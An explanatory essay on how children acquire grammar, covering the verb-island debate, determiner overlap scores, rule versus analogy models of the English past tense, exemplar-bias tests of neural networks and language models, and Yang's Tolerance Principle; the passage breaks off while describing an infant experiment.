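Children of 21 months can say very few verbs, so it is hard to see how they could have compared enough of them to find a general pattern. *Syntactic bootstrapping* (Fisher, Gertner and colleagues, 2010) explains the result by early abstraction. On this account, a child who hears "kiss" tends from the start to represent the kisser as an agent (the one who acts) coming before a verb, not only as the person who comes before "kiss." She can therefore apply the pattern to the next verb she hears.

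If the result holds, the strict verb island hypothesis is wrong, because these children knew something about word order that was not tied to a particular verb. But their knowledge may have been quite crude. *Preschoolers’ Early Sentence Comprehension* describes a later experiment by Gertner and Fisher in which 21-month-olds heard "The duck and the bunny are blicking." The children looked at a video of the duck acting on the bunny as often as they did after a transitive sentence. They looked less often at a video of the bunny acting.

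These children seem to have used a shortcut, treating the first of two nouns as the agent. The shortcut works for any verb, so it counts as abstraction, but it is not yet English grammar. In a passive such as "The duck was chased by the bunny," the first noun is the subject but the agent comes last. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith had argued that researchers would need such sentences to show that children have the category of subject.

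Two-year-olds also don't always follow word order when interpreting sentences. When they hear "The car is pushing the cow," some think the cow is pushing the car, presumably because a cow is more likely than a car to act. *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* contrasts these errors with the sentences children produce at the same age, in which they use the correct word order with surprising consistency.

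### Did the practice trials teach the answer?

Before the test, Gertner and her colleagues gave the children some practice with familiar verbs. The children heard sentences such as "The bunny's hugging the duck" while both screens showed the bunny doing something to the duck. Then they saw the duck act on the bunny and heard a sentence that began with "the duck." The test used the same two characters, so a child could have learned during practice to watch the duck when a sentence starts with "the duck."

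Dittmar, Abbot-Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Young German Children's Early Syntactic Competence*, tested whether practice sentences help 21-month-olds understand transitive sentences with invented verbs. Half of the 48 German children heard ten practice sentences like "The frog is washing the monkey." The rest saw the same videos but heard only phrases such as "This is called washing." All of them then heard transitive sentences with invented verbs about the frog and the monkey. The children who had heard the practice sentences looked at the matching screen 55% of the time, which was significantly above chance, while the others looked at it 51% of the time, which was not. Even the first group succeeded only with the second invented verb.

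The practice may have taught the children to link "the frog" at the start of a sentence with a frog that acts, or it may have reminded them of a general pattern they already knew but could not yet use reliably. Dittmar and colleagues discuss both explanations, and their results fit either. The results are also less clear than they first appear, because the difference between 55% and 51% is small and the researchers compared each group with chance, not with the other group.

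Other attempts have had mixed results. *Abstract knowledge of word order by 19 months* combined the looking method with odd word orders like Akhtar's and reported that French-learning infants already represented their language's word order abstractly. Rose Scott and colleagues, who used animations such as a ball jumping over a flower, found that English-learning children understood transitive sentences with new verbs even without practice trials.

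But the largest of these studies, Donnelly and Kidd's *On the Structure and Source of Individual Differences in Toddlers' Comprehension* (2021), found no effect in 92 Australian two-year-olds. It used Gertner's task without transitive practice sentences, and the children looked at the matching screen 51% of the time. The data were about 30 times more likely if the children were looking at random than if there was an effect as large as Gertner's.

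This result is strong evidence against the effect being robust, but it doesn't show that the children lacked the grammar. They did only slightly better than chance when they heard "Find washing!" and had to choose between two familiar actions. Since they could already say an average of about 55 verbs, the task was probably a poor measure of what they knew.

Donnelly and Kidd add that even a clear result would not settle the theoretical dispute, because neither theory predicts the age at which children should pass. They compared individual children instead. If children get the transitive as a ready-made abstract pattern, a group of two-year-olds should divide into those who have it and those who don't. If they build it gradually, the children should fall along a continuous range. The looking times were too noisy to distinguish between these two outcomes.

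The evidence is firmer at age three. Three-year-olds who have just heard "Give the lion the ball!" find "Show the horse the book" easier to understand and "Show the horn to the dog" harder, because they expect the noun after the verb to name whoever receives something. The verb changes from "give" to "show", so the children must be carrying over the sentence pattern. As Fisher and colleagues point out, they could not do this if their knowledge of sentences were strictly tied to individual words.

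### What "a" and "the" can show

Adults can put either "a" or "the" before almost any countable singular noun. Children hardly ever make mistakes with these words, which could mean that they know this too or are repeating phrases they have heard. Julian Pine and Elena Lieven (1997) tried to find out which by calculating an overlap score, the share of a child's nouns that she uses with both words. A child who says "a ball," "the ball," "a cup" and "the moon" uses one of her three nouns with both, so she scores 33%.

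The scores for 11 children aged one to three ranged from 0 to 23%. The children used the two words with almost separate sets of nouns, so Pine and Lieven concluded that the children did not yet have a category that included both words.

In 2013 the linguist Charles Yang replied that scores like these are to be expected. A noun that a child says only once can't appear with both articles, and in any recording most nouns occur only once or twice. Suppose a child can use either article with a noun, but one of them is right for what she wants to say two thirds of the time. If she says the noun twice, the chance that she uses the same article both times is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9, so the chance that she uses both articles is 4/9, or 0.44. If she says it three times, the chance that she uses both is 1 − (2/3)³ − (1/3)³, or 0.67.

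Most nouns are more lopsided than this. People say "the bathroom" much more often than "a bathroom," but "a bath" more often than "the bath." Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, report that a noun's favourite article accounts for about 82% of its uses on average, in a large collection of American English and also in the speech of young children and their mothers. With that figure, the chances are lower still:

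| Times the child says the noun | Chance of hearing both articles if the favourite has 2/3 of uses | Chance if the favourite has 82% of uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Yang's full test calculates the overlap that a speaker would show if she could combine any noun with either article. It uses only three numbers from a recording: how many article-noun pairs it contains (S), how many different nouns (N), and how strongly nouns favour one article. The test assumes that nouns follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common noun occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The r-th most common noun should therefore occur about S/(r × H) times, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

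For example, if a child uses 100 different nouns in 420 pairs, we should expect the most common noun about 81 times, the tenth about 8 times, and each of the 60 least common fewer than twice on average. Yang then works out each noun's chance of appearing with both articles and averages these chances over all the nouns.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang applied the test to recordings of 12 English-speaking children aged two to three. A fully productive grammar would give an average overlap of 24.2%, and the children's was 25.1%. Their mothers' overlap was 30.1%, compared with an expected 32.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The overlap in a large collection of printed texts is also lower than that of some children, although professional writers know how to use "a" and "the."

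Yang is right that a low overlap score does not show that a child lacks general knowledge, but a score that fits a productive grammar does not show that the child has it either. A child who had memorised many adult phrases, and repeated each about as often as adults say it, would also pass Yang's test. Of 45 language models that Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested, 30 passed, even though many of them seemed to choose between "a" and "the" without regard to what the speakers were talking about.

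For this reason they also checked whether children change articles as often as adults do when replying about the same thing. When a mother says "I'll make you a gate," her child may answer "Found a gate," but after "Have you ever had an itch?" the natural reply is "That's the itch over there." The children changed articles 22.6% of the time, and adults talking to each other did so 21.5% of the time. This is better evidence that children know what articles are for, though it measures only how often they switch, not whether they switch in the right places.

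### Does the use of articles become more general with age?

Pine and his colleagues returned to the question in 2013 by comparing children with their caregivers, and took the caregivers' higher overlap as a sign that the children's knowledge was more limited. Vázquez Martínez and Yang object that adults talk more. Overlap rises with the number of times each noun is used, and the mothers in their recordings used each noun 6.2 times on average, compared with 4.2 for the children. This is a good objection to a comparison of raw scores, but not to one that uses equal amounts of speech from children and caregivers.

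Meylan, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *The emergence of an abstract grammatical category*, used a statistical model in which a child's choice of article depends partly on what she has heard with that noun and partly on knowledge that applies to all nouns. They estimated how much each contributed in 27 children. General knowledge contributed little at first and more later, including in a very detailed set of recordings of one child. They concluded that children probably start without rich grammatical knowledge but begin to generalise quickly. Vázquez Martínez and Yang are not convinced, because recordings capture so little of what a child hears that the model did not reach a definite answer in most cases.

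In *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner–noun combinations* (2024), Alhama, Foushee and colleagues also argue for gradual growth, using recordings of 64 children made every four months. They counted a child as productive once she had used both "a" and "the" with each of at least two nouns in one session. On average, the children first used an article at about 22 months and became productive at about 30 months. Most had said at least two nouns twice each in an earlier session, so they could have met the criterion sooner.

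But Yang's calculation shows that this last point is weak. If nouns favour one article 82% of the time, even a fully productive speaker who says just two nouns twice each has less than a one in ten chance of using both articles with both nouns. Alhama and colleagues checked whether children passed only because they had started to talk more. They took random samples from each child's first successful session, each no larger than the child's largest earlier session, and only about 20% of these samples met the criterion. They stress that this is higher than the rate of zero in the earlier sessions, but that rate had to be zero because those sessions were by definition the ones before the child first passed. At least part of the several-month delay may therefore be due to how little the younger children said.

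In comprehension experiments that Alhama and colleagues cite, infants of 14 to 16 months learning French or German could use an article to work out that the unfamiliar word after it was a noun. So, as with word order, children show general knowledge of articles much earlier when they listen than when they speak.

### Why early knowledge need not be innate

Fisher and Tomasello disagree less about the facts than their exchange might suggest. Fisher does not claim that children have adult syntactic competence "from the start", and she thinks that early language mixes general knowledge with knowledge about particular words. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith accepted that children may have a weak general pattern for transitive sentences from about the age of two. Both sides can agree that two-year-olds know some things that apply to more than one verb and that they get better at using this knowledge,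 but they still disagree about where it comes from.

The age at which children first show abstract grammar cannot settle whether they learned it from what they heard. Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate that a child between two and three has heard about 10 to 20 million words, which is a lot of experience from which to learn that agents usually come first, or that "a" and "the" go with the same nouns. Alhama and colleagues trained a neural network on the speech of the parents in their study, without giving it any grammatical categories. The network met their criterion for productivity at about the same point as the children.

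Fisher and colleagues have a better argument for an unlearned contribution, one that does not depend on the children's age. Deaf children whose hearing parents do not expose them to a sign language invent their own gestures, known as home sign, and commonly use gesture order to distinguish who acts from who is acted on. They can hardly have learned this from a language they never encountered. Similarly, young speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India, rely mainly on the number of nouns to tell whether someone is causing something to happen, even though a verb ending shows this more reliably.

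Fisher and colleagues conclude that children have an unlearned expectation that each noun in a sentence matches one participant in an event. But this expectation need not be specific to language. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith had already suggested that such biases could come from how people think in general, including their ability to see what different situations have in common. A child who naturally thinks of events in terms of who did what to whom could apply that way of thinking to her first sentences or gestures without having a universal grammar.

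## How can a rule be told apart from an analogy?

A two-year-old who assumes that the first noun in a sentence names the one who acts, whatever the verb, has generalised across verbs. She may have stored a rule, or she may compare each new sentence with ones she remembers. For regular patterns, the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) counted the nouns formed from English "-ish" adjectives in a large collection of text, and found 1,502 like "selfishness" and none ending in "-ishity." A speaker who has the rule "add -ness after -ish" will turn the invented adjective "friquish" into "friquishness," but so will a speaker who has no rule and copies similar adjectives, because they all take "-ness." Hofmann and colleagues gave 50 invented "-ish" adjectives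 to a rule-based computer model and an analogy-based one, and both chose "-ness" every time. They then compared both models with the language model GPT-J.

Perfectly regular behaviour is therefore no evidence for a rule over an analogy. Researchers need cases where the two predict different results. The English past tense has many of these because it mixes regular and irregular verbs.

### The past-tense debate

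Children learning English go through roughly three stages with the past tense. At first they use only a few common forms, such as "came," "went" and "looked," and mostly get them right. Then they begin to add "-ed" to new verbs, including invented ones, so that "rick" becomes "ricked." They also add it to irregular verbs, so a child who used to say "came" may now say "comed" or "camed." Over several years the correct irregular forms return. The stages overlap, and a child may use two or three versions of the same past tense in one conversation. Many psychologists took "ricked" and "comed" as strong evidence that children had learned a rule.

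In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* presented a neural network that went through similar stages without being given any such rule. Its input units represent the sounds of a verb's base form, and its output units represent the sounds of the past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, and all the connections start at a strength of zero. During training, a program compares the network's output for a verb with the correct past tense. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the program slightly strengthens its connections from the active input units, and if the unit is on when it should be off, the program weakens them.

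No unit or connection in this network stands for "add -ed" or for any particular verb. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network to a honeycomb. We can describe a honeycomb's regular shape with a rule, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, not from a rule inside the wax.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They admired the model's precision but listed eight failings, including that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, and did not master the English past tense. They also made an argument that still applies to language models: a network may be following rules even if nobody can point to one in it, since the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems does not show any rules either. A network might replace rules, or it might be the machinery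 that carries them out.

The dual-mechanism model, which Pinker and Prince defended, combines rules with analogy. A rule adds "-ed" to any verb, while irregular past tenses come from a memory in which similar words influence each other. This memory explains why people often give "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling."

In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson list three predictions of this theory: children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, they should apply it uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage could disrupt the rule system separately from the memory. Connectionists, who explain language by networks like Rumelhart and McClelland's, predict the opposite on all three. Researchers can test whether speakers apply the ending uniformly by asking adults about invented verbs, but they first need a working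 model of analogy to know exactly what it predicts.

### A model that works by analogy

The Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed to explain how people sort things into categories, stores every example and has no rules. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Information*, to a study of invented verbs, describe a version for past tenses. It first measures the distance d between a new verb and each stored verb, which is the smallest total cost of turning one into the other. Adding or removing a sound costs 1, and replacing a sound costs between 0 and 1, depending on how different the two sounds are. The model then converts distance into similarity:

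similarity = exp(−d / s)

A verb identical to the new one has a similarity of 1, and similarity falls quickly as distance grows. The setting s controls how quickly. If s is small, only the closest verbs matter, and if it is large, more distant verbs count too. (The full formula also has an exponent, p, which Rácz and colleagues set to 1, so that it drops out.)

Finally, the model adds up the similarities for each possible past tense:

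support for an outcome = total similarity to stored verbs with that outcome ÷ total similarity to all stored verbs

The result lies between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the chance that a speaker will choose that outcome.

A learner that works only by analogy with stored verbs can look as if it has a general rule. If a new verb is so strange that it is equally unlike every stored verb, the similarities cancel out, and the support for "-ed" is the share of stored verbs that take it. Since most English verbs are regular, the learner will add "-ed" even to very odd verbs. A speaker who does the same with such a verb therefore doesn't necessarily have a rule.

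### A model that works by rules

Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes built the Minimal Generalization Learner, which starts from individual words and forms rules by comparing them. Albright and Hayes, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, explain how it works:

1. The model turns each pair of present and past forms into a rule for that word alone. "Miss" and "missed" give the rule "add t after miss," since the ending of "missed" sounds like a t.
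2. It compares rules that make the same change. It keeps the sounds next to the change that both words share. Where the next sounds differ, it keeps only the features they have in common, and it replaces everything further away with a variable. "Miss" and "press" give the rule "add t after a vowel like these two, followed by s."
3. It compares the new rules with further words. "Laugh" ends in an f sound. Both f and s are voiceless fricatives, which are consonants that speakers make by forcing air through a narrow gap without using the voice. The model now has a rule that adds t after a voiceless fricative.
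4. It counts how many known verbs each rule could apply to (its scope) and how many of them it gets right (its hits). Hits divided by scope is the rule's reliability.

The model keeps the narrow rules along with the broad ones. It ends up with one very general rule for "-ed," many more specific rules for regular verbs, and rules for groups of irregular verbs such as "fling" and "cling."

The rules refer to features, so they can cover sounds absent from the model's training data. Some English speakers pronounce "Bach" with the German final consonant, which English lacks. They agree that the past tense of "to out-Bach" ends in t, and the model also produces t.

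A rule that is right 990 times out of 1,000 deserves more trust than one that is right five times out of five, although its reliability is lower. The model therefore adjusts reliability for the amount of evidence:

p = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p − z × √(p(1 − p) / scope)

The larger z is, the more the model penalises rules based on few words. If z is 1, the rule with five hits out of five has a confidence of 0.79, and the one with 990 out of 1,000 has 0.99. To form the past tense of a new verb, the model finds the rule with the highest confidence for each possible change and uses that confidence as the resulting form's score.

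One odd verb can make this procedure overrate a broad rule. In Albright and Hayes's illustration, a learner has a rule that adds t after consonants such as s and p, and it works for 300 of 360 verbs. Then the learner hears "burnt." The narrowest rule that covers the old verbs and "burn" adds t after any consonant, which is right for 301 of 511 verbs. With a reliability of 0.59, this rule would make "prant" a fairly acceptable past tense of "pran." Albright and Hayes added a check on what a broader rule contributes beyond a narrower one. Here the broader rule gains one hit from 151 extra verbs, so the model gives it a lower confidence score. However, people rated forms like "prant" surprisingly highly, and the model fitted their ratings best with the check turned off. Albright and Hayes suspect that the ratings were higher because "burnt" sounds literary to Americans.

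### One invented verb, two answers

Imagine a learner who knows only six verbs and hears a new one, "drife," which rhymes with "life." To keep the arithmetic simple, let every change of sound cost 1. With s at 0.9, the value that Rácz and colleagues used, the Generalized Context Model gives these similarities:

| Known verb | Past tense | Distance from "drife" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | drove | 1 | 0.329 |
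| ride | rode | 2 | 0.108 |
| press | pressed | 3 | 0.036 |
| laugh | laughed | 3 | 0.036 |
| cough | coughed | 3 | 0.036 |
| miss | missed | 4 | 0.012 |

The two irregular verbs have a total similarity of about 0.44 and the four regular ones about 0.12. The support for "drofe" is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.12), or 79%, and most of it comes from "drive." With s at 0.4, the value in Albright and Hayes's version of the model, the support would be 98%.

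The Minimal Generalization Learner gives the other answer. From the four regular verbs, it forms a rule that adds t after a voiceless fricative, with four hits out of four. From "drive" and "ride," it forms a rule that changes the vowel to an o between r and a voiced consonant such as v or d, with two hits out of two. The vowel rule does not apply to "drife" because f is voiceless, so the model can produce only "drifed," with a confidence of 0.75 if z is 1.

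The models also respond differently to more evidence. Suppose the learner hears 20 more regular verbs that end in s or f but are otherwise as unlike "drife" as "miss" is. The rule now has 24 hits out of 24, and its confidence rises to 0.95. In the analogical model, each new verb adds only 0.012 to the regular side. "Drofe" stays ahead with 55%, because a single close neighbour can outweigh a couple of dozen distant ones, even if they all share the property the rule uses.

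With real vocabularies, which are much larger, the two models often favor the same form. Rácz and colleagues tested both on the invented verb "splive." The analogical model compared it with 14 irregular verbs such as "drive" and 1,301 regular ones, and gave "splived" a score of 0.57. In the rule model, the regular rule was right for 698 of 712 verbs, while the rule that produces "splove" was right for only three of eight ("drive," "strive" and "dive," but not others such as "arrive"). The model weighed the two rules against each other and gave "splived" a score of 0.73.

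### What people do with invented verbs

Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, compared both kinds of model with the judgments of English speakers. They trained the rule model on 4,253 verbs and used its predictions to choose 41 invented verbs. The model predicted that some, such as "blafe," would sound especially good with a regular past tense, and others, such as "spling," with an irregular one. "Bize" would sound good with either and "gude" with neither. In one experiment, people read sentences containing an invented verb and then filled in its past tense. For "rife," they typically gave "rifed" and occasionally "rofe." In another, people rated several possible past tenses on a scale from 1 to 7.

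People preferred regular forms overall, but they liked some more than others. Their ratings correlated with the rule model's scores at 0.75 for regular past tenses and 0.57 for irregular ones. They particularly liked the regular forms of verbs that end in a voiceless fricative, such as "blafe." Real English verbs with these endings are always regular, though few speakers can have noticed this.

This result is a problem for the dual-mechanism model, in which a single rule produces every regular past tense and should treat "blafe" and "gude" alike. Albright and Hayes checked whether the model could be defended on the grounds that "splinged" sounds bad only because "splung," which comes from memory, sounds so good. They found that competition from irregular forms could not fully explain the differences among the regular ones.

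Albright and Hayes also argued that analogy alone could not explain the results. The purely analogical model sometimes favoured implausible past tenses because of one very similar verb, as with "drofe." It also missed patterns that depend on an abstract property of the verb. They concluded that speakers do use rules, but that they use many, with different degrees of confidence in each.

Their case against the dual-mechanism model is stronger than their case against analogy. They chose the invented verbs so that the rule model's predictions would vary widely, which may have given that model an advantage. They also tried an analogical model by the linguist Royal Skousen and found no settings that fitted their data well, but the failure of two analogical models does not rule out all the others. Rácz and colleagues found cases where analogy does better. Their version of the rule model could not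 form an irregular past tense for 28 of 156 invented verbs, because English has too few suitable verbs to support a rule. Yet people gave irregular past tenses to verbs such as "cheen" and "kleem," on the pattern of "keep" and "kept." The analogical model can account for these answers because it does not need the known verbs to form a neat class.

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back at the past-tense debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won. Rumelhart and McClelland's main ideas had spread anyway, and researchers were giving much more attention to the statistics of the language people hear.

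### A test with colours and shapes

Researchers cannot control which verbs an adult has heard. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) designed a test in which the researchers choose all the examples. For example, the objects might be green or purple, and either diamonds or circles. A green object is a "dax" and a purple one is a "fep," whatever its shape. The learner sees some of these objects with their names and then has to name a green circle, which it has never seen.

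| Training | Objects the learner sees |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) |

After zero-shot training, every sensible learner should call the green circle a dax. A learner with a rule relies on colour, while one who compares examples finds that the green circle shares its colour with the dax and shares nothing with the fep.

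Partial exposure adds a purple circle. For a learner with a rule, this changes nothing, and if anything it confirms that shape is irrelevant, since feps now come in both shapes. But for a learner who goes by overall similarity, the green circle now resembles the dax in colour and one of the feps in shape, so the choice becomes a toss-up. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure exemplar bias like this:

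exemplar bias = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

A learner with a rule scores 0. One who is always right after zero-shot training and guesses after partial exposure scores 0.5.

A learner might also do badly because shape is easier for it to learn than colour. To measure this separately, Dasgupta and colleagues use a third kind of training, with only green diamonds and purple circles. Colour and shape then predict the name equally well, so the name the learner gives the green circle shows which one it relies on.

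They first checked the measure on statistical models whose workings they understood. A simple linear model, which can only learn a rule of this kind, scored 0, and a model based on similarity scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and the larger ones had more exemplar bias than the smallest.

They then trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" in the role of the irrelevant shape. A network that had never seen the word correctly classified 84% of the test reviews containing it. In the partial-exposure condition, the word appeared in training, but only in reviews of the opposite kind (in negative ones, say, if the test reviews were positive). Accuracy fell to 30%, and the difference of 0.54 is the exemplar bias. That figure probably overstates how much the network relied on similarity, because a single word was also much easier to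 learn than the tone of a review. When both predicted the answer equally well in training, the network classified only 20% of the test reviews correctly.

Dasgupta and colleagues could allow for this problem in their experiments with photographs of faces, which tested six pairs of features. Some exemplar bias remained even when the features were equally easy to learn. In one case, the networks had to recognise blond men as blond. They were right 68% of the time if their training photographs included no men, but only 50% of the time if the photographs also included men with other hair colours. The extra photographs were consistent with what the networks had learned without them, so they would not have made a rule-based learner less accurate.

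The networks may only have been following correlations, since partial exposure creates a correlation between circles and the name "fep." Dasgupta and colleagues answer that accuracy hardly fell with other mixtures of training examples in which the correlation was just as strong. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because those mixtures had to include some examples of the combination being tested.

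### Weights and context

A language model can draw on information stored in its weights during training and on information in its context, the text it is currently processing. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used the partial-exposure test to find out whether models generalise from both in the same way. They began with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and artificial stimuli. Each stimulus was a list of numbers whose two halves stood in for colour and shape.

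The transformers always followed the rule when they learned the examples during training and so had to store them in their weights. When the examples were in the context, as a series of 12 stimuli with their labels, the transformers chose the two competing labels equally often, as a learner that compares examples would. Chan and colleagues had first taught these transformers to use examples in their context, using tasks that gave no advantage to either approach.

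The film and face networks also stored what they learned in their weights, and they showed exemplar bias, so the answer is not the same for all neural networks. The two papers used different kinds of network and very different material, and they do not show which difference matters.

Training on language changed the results for context. Chan and colleagues tested a model with 70 billion weights that had learned to predict text from the web. Their version of the test used words for colours and shapes, with nonsense words as labels. The model tended to use colour even when shape was an equally good guide, so they took that tendency as the baseline. Relative to this baseline, the model used colour more often when only colour predicted the label, and shape more often when only shape did, so it was partly following a rule. A model with 7 billion weights did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved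 almost exactly like a learner that compares examples.

Chan and colleagues suggest that this happens because language is full of patterns that hold across many words, so a model that learns to predict text also learns to look for rules in its context. They trained a small transformer on artificial tasks that could only be solved with a rule, and it then applied rules to new examples in its context too. This shows that training on rule-based tasks can have this effect, but not that training on language caused it in the large model.

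They did not test how the large model generalises from its weights, which hold most of a language model's knowledge of grammar, because that would have required controlling its training text and training it again. The results also date from 2022, and models have changed a great deal since, so the results are a better guide to how to run such a test than to what a current model would do.

### Can a learner do without abstractions?

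Ambridge's radical proposal, that speakers store only exemplars and never abstractions, applies the idea behind the Generalized Context Model to all of language. The journal *First Language* published it in 2020 with many commentaries. Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank asked in the title of theirs what counts as an exemplar model.

Everything a speaker learns about a language comes from examples in some way. If learning from examples is enough to make something an exemplar model, then even the Minimal Generalization Learner is one, since all its rules begin as single pairs of words. The Generalized Context Model also uses abstractions. Rácz and colleagues sorted the irregular verbs into four classes, such as those that change like "drive," before the model compared anything, and they acknowledge that this gives it a head start. The model also measures distance using features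 that many sounds share. A claim that speakers store no abstractions means little until we know which of these things count as abstractions.

Neural language models make the question harder still, because their weights hold a compressed summary of their training examples. As Misra and Kim (2023) point out in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, such a model does not keep individual sentences as a pure exemplar model would, and it isn't given explicit abstractions either. They studied how BERT, a model that fills in missing words, learns a new word from a single sentence such as "I saw a wug run." BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and in this experiment only the numbers for the new word could change. As BERT learned "wug," the word's numbers moved towards those of familiar nouns, and those for a new adjective moved towards those of familiar adjectives.

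Misra and Kim then gave new words numbers picked at random, instead of learned, from the region where the nouns, or another class of words, lie. In tests that compared two classes at a time, BERT fitted these words into the right kind of sentence between 70% and 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A new word seems able to behave like a noun just by being close to the nouns that BERT already knows. This fits both descriptions, because the region works like a category but consists of the positions of individual words.

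Ambridge adopted a similar view in a reply to the commentators, subtitled "You're all right, and I've changed my mind." As Dasgupta and colleagues mention, psychologists who study categories had already suggested that rules and exemplars are two ends of a scale. A learner's position on it depends on how many features of a new case the learner takes into account. The learner who says "drofe" uses every sound in the verb, while the one who says "drifed" uses only the last.

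## What tells a learner how far to extend a pattern?

From about the age of three, children sometimes say things like "Don't giggle me" and "She falled me down." They treat "giggle" and "fall" as if they worked like "roll," which can take an object. Linguists call these overgeneralisation errors. Other examples are "comed" and "I said them no," which follows the pattern of "I gave them lunch." Children eventually stop making these errors, although adults rarely correct them systematically.

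Both item-based and rule-based accounts of child grammar have to explain what tells a child how far to extend a pattern. Children say things like "Don't giggle me," which they would never say if they only repeated what they had heard. They later stop making such errors, which a rule for all verbs would not explain.

### A limit on exceptions

Charles Yang has proposed an exact limit on how many exceptions a rule can have, called the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to N words, a learner will adopt it only if no more than N / ln N of them are exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions, the learner memorises the words that follow the pattern and does not extend it.

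The limit comes from comparing two ways of finding a word in memory, as Yang explains in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*. Suppose a speaker wants the past tense of a verb and searches a mental list one verb at a time, with the most common verb at the top. Finding the verb in position i takes i steps. Under Zipf's law, that verb accounts for 1/(i × H_N) of all uses, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Multiplying the two gives 1/H_N for every position, so over the whole list:

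average steps without a rule = N / H_N

A speaker with a rule lists only the exceptions, of which there are e. She has to check all of them before she applies the rule, or she would say "goed." A regular verb therefore takes e steps, while an exception takes e / H_e on average. Yang weights the two by their shares of the N words:

average steps with a rule = (e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e

For nine words, a full list takes 3.18 steps on average. A rule with four exceptions takes 3.08 and a rule with five takes 3.44, so the rule is faster than the list with four exceptions but slower with five. Yang then replaces H_N with ln N, which is close to it for large N, and gets a break-even point of roughly N / ln N. This approximation makes little difference for 100 words, where Yang's formula gives a limit of 21.7 exceptions and Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, got 23.2 by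 solving the original equation numerically.

| Words the rule could apply to (N) | Exceptions allowed (N / ln N) | Share of N |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1 | 46% |
| 16 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,022 | 147 | 14% |

The last row covers the English past tense. In five million words of speech to children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense. Only 127 were irregular, which is few enough that children should learn to add "-ed" to new verbs. In the same speech, eight verbs end in "-ing," but only "sing," "ring" and "spring" change to "-ang." The five exceptions, which include "bring" and "swing," are too many for a rule, and children hardly ever extend this pattern to other verbs.

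The principle can also explain why children stop making an error. Yang listed verbs that describe giving or telling, starting with the most common, and checked which ones people use in the pattern "give her the book." Of the first 40 verbs, 10 do not occur in it, just under the limit of 10.8. A child who knows only these verbs should adopt the rule and say things like "Should I whisper you something?" Of the first 50 verbs, 16 do not, which is above the limit of 12.8. As the child learns more verbs, she should therefore drop the rule and remember which verbs allow the pattern. She may also look for smaller classes of verbs in which a rule still works.

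This explanation is elegant because the child needs no correction and the same calculation accounts for both the error and its disappearance. But allowing learners to divide words into smaller classes whenever a rule fails gives the theory a lot of freedom to fit the data. Yang tries to limit that freedom by requiring evidence that children already know the classes. German children, for instance, know the gender of nouns before they master plurals, so they could learn a separate plural rule for each gender.

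The result also depends on which words count towards N. The usage-based linguist Adele Goldberg objected that children hear "pre-" with only a few of the nouns they know, so the principle seems to imply that they could never learn to use it freely. Yang replied that learners don't have to consider every possible use of a word they know, so "milk" and "truck" don't count. That seems fair, but the formula then gives a precise answer only after someone has decided which words to count.

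### Do children follow the limit?

In *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), Schuler, Yang and Newport taught an invented language with nine nouns to 15 children aged five to eight and to 20 adults. Some participants learned five nouns that formed the plural with "ka" and four that each had a different ending. Others learned three nouns with "ka" and six exceptions. All the participants then saw pictures of new objects, heard the singular and had to give the plural.

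Children in the first group used "ka" for 92% of the new plurals, and those in the second for only 17%. Six of the seven children in the first group used it every time. Adults in the first group used it 65% of the time and those in the second 52%, roughly as often as they had heard it in plural sentences. The difference between the two adult groups was not significant.

The Tolerance Principle predicts the children's results, but so does a simpler strategy. A child who extends an ending only if most nouns take it would also use "ka" when five of the nine nouns they learned were regular, but not when only three were.

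This experiment also raises a problem with the reason for the limit. The regular nouns were the most common, so a speaker with the rule would have to check four rare exceptions before almost every plural. If the nouns followed Zipf's law exactly, that would take about 3.7 steps on average, compared with 3.2 for a full list. The children adopted the rule even though it would have slowed them down. Yang acknowledges this and calls the principle "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective."

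Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, ruled out the simpler strategy by using two mixtures in which most examples followed the rule. They played Russian recordings to 48 infants aged 14 months who were not learning the language. In each example that followed the rule, a three-word sentence was followed by the same sentence with its first two words swapped, as in "Dozhd' zalil cherdak" and "Zalil dozhd' cherdak." The exceptions were sentences without a swapped version. The infants heard the 16 items four times over about seven minutes while they played with toys. They then heard new sentences, some with the same swap and others with a different one.

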